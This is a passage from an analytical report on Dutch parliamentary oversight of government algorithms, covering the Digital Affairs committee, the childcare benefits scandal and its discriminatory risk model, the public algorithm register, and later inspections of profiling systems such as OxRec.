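The standing committee on Digital Affairs introduced itself a few weeks after the March 2021 election, according to Computable. Buitenweg had left parliament by then and never sat on the committee.

When the report came out, Computable (2020) asked whether such a committee would prevent new IT failures in government. Because Buitenweg's committee had studied parliament's knowledge and not the management of IT projects, it is fairer to ask whether members now discuss digital subjects together and know more about them. No formal evaluation appears to exist, so the best evidence comes from the standing committee's own papers.

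The Digital Future committee appears to have solved much of the fragmentation. In January 2026, the economic affairs minister and the state secretary for the interior each sent parliament a letter with their digital plans for the year. This time the same committee received both letters and put them on the agenda of one meeting, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 21 januari 2026* (2026). The committee also planned a single meeting on the digital parts of the interior, economic affairs and justice budgets.

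Parliament has dealt with the lack of a referee that Bosma described by naming one committee to lead on each subject and others to follow it. For example, the Digital Affairs committee led on a letter about the government's plans for AI factories, and the economic affairs, defence and education committees followed.

The standing committee has also taken up the recommendations on knowledge and Europe. It appointed two members to follow the EU's proposed regulation on cloud and AI development. That same month, it organised a technical briefing and a round table on the planned takeover of Solvinity, a company that hosts DigiD, which Dutch people use to log in to government services.

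The Digital Affairs committee's work on the rule of law in digital government comes closest to what Buitenweg's committee had in mind. The Digital Affairs committee put the subject on its knowledge agenda and appointed Barbara Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) and Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist NSC as rapporteurs. In July 2025 it decided to publish their final report with a "digital test", a guide to help the whole chamber examine how a law will work in digital practice, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken* (2025). The guide could spread knowledge beyond the committee if members of other committees use it when they examine bills.

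There is less evidence that more members have become involved. Only four attended a debate on digital government recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2023), one more than at the December 2019 debate where Özütok spoke for GroenLinks. One of them, Van Weerdenburg, had already sat on Buitenweg's committee. Having a separate committee also does not guarantee that algorithms get priority. In January 2026, the committee's debate on the use of algorithms and data ethics still had no date.

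## The benefits scandal and the algorithm register

Less than eight months after Buitenweg presented *Update vereist*, the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal led the Tweede Kamer to ask for a public register of government algorithms. The register overlaps with what Buitenweg had sought in 2018, but her party leader, Jesse Klaver, proposed the motion for it.

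### How small errors became large debts

Under a law of 2004, working parents receive childcare benefit in advance, on the basis of their own estimates, and the tax authority works out the final amount later. Parliament and the government knew that some estimates would be wrong and deliberately left that risk with the parents, as Bouwmeester (2023) shows in *System failure in the digital welfare state*. The authority became stricter after 2010 because of worries about cost and fraud, and stricter again in 2013, after a case of large-scale fraud by a Bulgarian criminal organisation. A parent could get into trouble as follows:

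1. A self-learning model selected recipients for closer checks. It treated a second nationality as a sign of a higher risk of fraud.
2. The authority found something wrong. In many cases this was a simple administrative error.
3. It stopped the benefit and demanded back everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, without considering what this would do to the family.
4. It could add a fine of up to 100% of the supposed fraud.
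5. Parents who objected sometimes waited years for a decision, and the authority obstructed new applications in the meantime.

The third step turned small errors into large debts. In a hypothetical case, a parent who received €15,000 and made a €300 mistake could owe the full €15,000.

Bouwmeester estimates that the authority wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. This figure includes only the recipients, not their children.

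The number of parents compensated is a poor guide to the true number of victims. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That would come to at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Bouwmeester's figure of 26,000 covers people the authority accused, while the 20,000 are people the ministry later accepted for compensation, so the report does not mean that 20,000 of the 26,000 came to no harm.

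*NRC* also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the mistake had delayed help for real victims. Many of them are still waiting. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation that handles most claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to complete 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027.

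### The model, the law and the courts

The model affected who came under suspicion, but the law and the officials who applied it determined how much people had to repay. If the authority had drawn names by lot, it would have picked a different group of parents, but those with small errors would still have faced ruinous debts.

Discrimination is the harm attributable to the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, where Buitenweg had been a commissioner, found that the tax authority selected parents of non-Dutch origin for checks considerably more often than parents of Dutch origin. The institute found this disparity in several kinds of checks, according to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026), so the model may not account for all of it. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority for processing applicants'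 data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

The law was harsh partly because it had no hardship clause, a provision that lets officials depart from the rules when the result would be unreasonable. Dutch social security laws usually have one, and the Council of State had advised that leaving it out could cause "grave injustices". After the Bulgarian case, the government also proposed a bill with tougher penalties. The state secretary for finance warned that these could hurt innocent people, but most members of the Tweede Kamer wanted the rules to be stricter still. The Council of State warned that the bill would weaken recipients' legal certainty and access to justice, and that parliament was moving too fast for proper scrutiny. Bouwmeester notes that both chambers passed the bill unanimously. GroenLinks must have supported it, though Buitenweg was not in parliament at the time.

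The Council of State's judicial division made matters worse by holding for years that the law required full recovery and overruling lower courts that took a milder view. In October 2019 it reversed its position, ruling that the authority could decide how much to reclaim and had to keep the consequences proportionate. Legal scholars still disagree about how much the law itself was to blame. Some call it draconian, while others argue that it always allowed proportionate decisions. The 2019 rulings support the second view, at least on the size of the recoveries, because the judges reached a milder result by reinterpreting the same law.

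In 2021 the Council acknowledged that benefit recipients had long gone without the protection they could expect from the highest administrative court. That June, Buitenweg joined the Council's advisory division, which had given the warnings but had not made the rulings. She had no part in either.

### Klaver's motion

On 19 January 2021, four days after the government resigned, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, asked the government to do three things:

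1. Stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth as variables in all its risk models, risk profiles, selection systems and blacklists.
2. Make sure that self-learning algorithms in risk models do not use these indicators either.
3. Set up a register describing which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and with which datasets, so that everyone can check whether they discriminate.

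Klaver's seven co-signatories were Azarkan, Jetten, Van Kooten-Arissen, Marijnissen, Ploumen, Ouwehand and Van Brenk. Buitenweg did not sign, but most of the signatories led their party's group in the chamber, so her absence does not indicate that she disagreed. The interior ministry later wrote that it was carrying out the chamber's wish, which implies that the chamber had adopted the motion.

Klaver's register would cover many more algorithms than the 2018 motion by Verhoeven, Buitenweg and Van Nispen, but it would reveal less about each one, since it would include no source code or audit.

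In the motion, Klaver and his co-signatories pointed out that removing nationality does not remove the risk of discrimination, because a model can build much the same profile from a postcode or even an IP address. Yet they relied on the public to spot such substitutes in the register, and did not ask the government to stop using postcodes. A register entry can show that a model uses postcodes, but only an audit of the model's results can show whether it therefore selects one ethnic group more often.

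But the 2018 motion had its own gap, because a government can't publish or audit algorithms it doesn't know it has. The justice committee asked for a list of all intrusive data analyses, such as SyRI, that central government carried out. On 20 May 2020 the government replied that there was no such list, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the answers. The committee's questions are listed without names, so this one can't be credited to Buitenweg, although she was her party's justice spokesperson.

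The government referred the committee to a survey by the national statistics office and an unfinished study by the Court of Audit, which checks public spending. The government was also developing an impact assessment for high-risk algorithms and wanted to examine whether public bodies should have to publish the results. It wrote that publication would in effect produce a list of the high-risk algorithms in use, so it had considered something like a register eight months before Klaver's motion. It also wrote that defining an "intrusive" algorithm raised many questions, a difficulty that later delayed the register as well.

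### The opening of the register

Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, followed Klaver's motion with one calling for a compulsory register. In an October 2022 progress letter on the two motions, Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs, promised to make registration compulsory, at least for high-risk algorithms (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022).

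The register went online on 21 December 2022. Van Huffelen explained how it worked in a letter that day (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). Public bodies described their own algorithms in a standard format and were responsible for the quality of their entries, which anyone could search in one place. An entry covered matters such as the algorithm's purpose, its impact and whether the organisation had analysed the risks before using it. Public bodies could leave out algorithms on legal or other legitimate grounds, for example in criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence or intelligence.

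Van Huffelen called this a first version and expected registration to become compulsory in 2024 at the earliest. The government first had to decide which algorithms had to be registered, and it wanted to wait for the EU's AI Act, which was to create a European database of high-risk systems. Otherwise, public bodies might have to register the same system twice under different definitions. But waiting also meant that the most important algorithms could stay out of the Dutch register while the negotiations in Brussels continued.

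The best argument for a register is that it helps people who are not affected by a particular decision. A parent who receives a demand for repayment sees only one case, but with a register, journalists, researchers, interest groups and members of parliament can examine the whole system and check whether it consistently disadvantages one group. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025) reports that several respondents made this point in a government consultation on algorithmic decisions. The point resembles Buitenweg's 2018 argument for collective court action.

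Three months after the register opened, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party summarised the criticism of it in *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023). She called the register potentially useful but objected that it was not binding, omitted many algorithms, gave no information about the algorithms' content, and exempted law enforcement. She asked the government to drop this exemption.

Leijten then softened the request so that a public body could still keep an algorithm secret to protect an investigation, if it gave reasons and let the regulator inspect how the algorithm worked. The chamber adopted the amended text on 4 April 2023, with GroenLinks in favour and the VVD and CDA against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. The new wording is close to Buitenweg's 2018 position, when she accepted secrecy for security reasons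 as long as somebody could test the algorithm.

On the same day, the chamber rejected a motion by Stephan van Baarle (DENK) and Barbara Kathmann (then PvdA) that would have obliged public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms. GroenLinks supported it, but D66 voted against, even though Jetten had signed Klaver's motion. The rejection seems inconsistent with the chamber's earlier request for a compulsory register, but some members may have thought the motion unnecessary because the government had already promised to make registration compulsory. All parties supported a motion by the CDA member Slootweg, which gave public bodies two years to tell residents which personal data and algorithms they use in decisions.

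### Attempts to fill it

The chamber returned to the subject on 20 February 2025, when those two years had almost passed. By then the register sorted algorithms into categories. Category A covers high-risk AI systems as defined by the AI Act, and category B covers other algorithms that directly affect people or organisations. The state secretary for digitalisation, Zsolt Szabó, wanted to fill the register by the end of 2025. Jesse Six Dijkstra (NSC) thought the register was still very limited and asked every ministry for a plan to register its category B algorithms, which include those that select people for checks.

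In a second motion, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra asked the government to tell people whenever automated risk selection had contributed to a decision about them, and to explain how they could object. Szabó left both motions to the chamber's judgement, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*.

Szabó opposed a motion by Doğukan Ergin of DENK, who wanted a simple list of algorithms whose selections affected people without meaningful human involvement. Szabó said that filling the register would meet this request. Ergin replied that only 4% of algorithms were in it, that nobody knew when the rest would follow, and that a list would take less work than full entries. He did not explain the 4% figure, and any percentage is a rough estimate without a complete inventory. But his main point was sound. Nearly five years after admitting that it had no list,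 the government was refusing to make one because it was working on the more ambitious register.

In July 2025 the government announced it would examine whether to amend the General Administrative Law Act, which sets the rules for official decisions. Under one proposal from the consultation, a public body that used an algorithm would have to explain in plain language which data and decision rules it used. The Council of State's advisory division had recommended much the same in August 2018, as the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations acknowledged. Buitenweg joined the division three years after that recommendation.

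Such a duty would help the person who receives the decision, which the register does not do well. It would come closer to Buitenweg's original demand for traceable decisions. The Institute for Human Rights and a private respondent had also called for compulsory registration. The government promised only to consider what part the register could play, and said it wanted to avoid rules that worked only on paper.

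On 26 March 2026 the register contained 1,392 algorithms, of which public bodies had classified 38, less than 3%, as high-risk AI systems. Registration was still voluntary. These figures come from the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, which also cites the data protection authority's finding that many municipal organisations had registered no algorithms. A large share of the municipal entries concerned office tasks such as processing email or removing names from documents. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much of the government's risk profiling is visible.

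There are several possible reasons for the low number of high-risk systems. The data protection authority thinks public bodies do not recognise them, partly because the definition is unclear. The Court of Audit pointed out in 2024 that public bodies assess their own systems and have an incentive to rate the risk as minimal, because fewer requirements then apply. Some systems may also be too simple to count as AI under the European definition even though they have serious consequences, so registering category B matters at least as much.

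### The advice to stop profiling

The government set up the state commission partly because of the benefits scandal. On 7 May 2026, according to the privacy organisation Privacy First (2026), the commission advised the government to stop its current data-driven profiling, including risk profiling, and to limit any further spread. This advice went well beyond calling for better registration.

The commission's main argument is that models that learn from selective checks send officials back to the same groups, a feedback loop that Buitenweg's committee had described in policing. Different agencies may also profile the same people repeatedly, which a test of a single system will not reveal. The commission also said that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works better than random checks. It recommended that they check people at random or check everyone instead. An agency that continued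 to use profiling should have to prove that it did not discriminate, directly or indirectly.

A few months earlier, the government had defended automated selection in a letter on Kathmann and Six Dijkstra's motion (Tweede Kamer, 2025). It argued that selection directs limited staff to cases that need attention, helps people correct mistakes early, and spares others unnecessary checks. The last point is a real objection to the commission's alternative, since random checks mostly fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Checking everyone is also expensive.

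But the argument depends on the model being more accurate than chance, and the commission complains that agencies often can't show this. Random checks would help settle the question, because an agency could compare their results with the model's. In its 2025 guidelines, the Institute for Human Rights takes a position between the two. It accepts that risk profiling can be lawful, but only if the organisation does everything it can to prevent discrimination, and it wants legislation and binding supervision.

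The probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk that people would reoffend. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported that OxRec had software errors, used wrong or badly outdated figures, and relied on data from a different group than the people being assessed. The algorithm also used variables that could lead to indirect discrimination against people with a migration background. The service had received warnings about this in 2020 but had taken no concrete action. The inspection found software errors that a register entry would not have exposed, even if it had correctly described OxRec's purpose and datasets.

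In November 2026 the data protection authority found that the tax authority failed ten of twelve checks, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Among other things, the tax authority could not show that humans played a meaningful part in decisions involving algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. It replied that it would need several more years to put data protection in order everywhere.

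On 5 December 2026, *de Volkskrant* reported that the benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm to look for parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the agency has used it since 2022 to offer parents a personal adviser before they run into debt, and by June 2024 more than 1,800 had accepted help, most of whom the algorithm had selected.

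The Court of Audit had nevertheless found serious flaws in May 2025. Advisers kept notes of their conversations with parents, and colleagues who investigate abuse could read them. The court worried that the agency could use the notes for supervision or fraud detection. Buitenweg had warned about this kind of function creep in December 2020.
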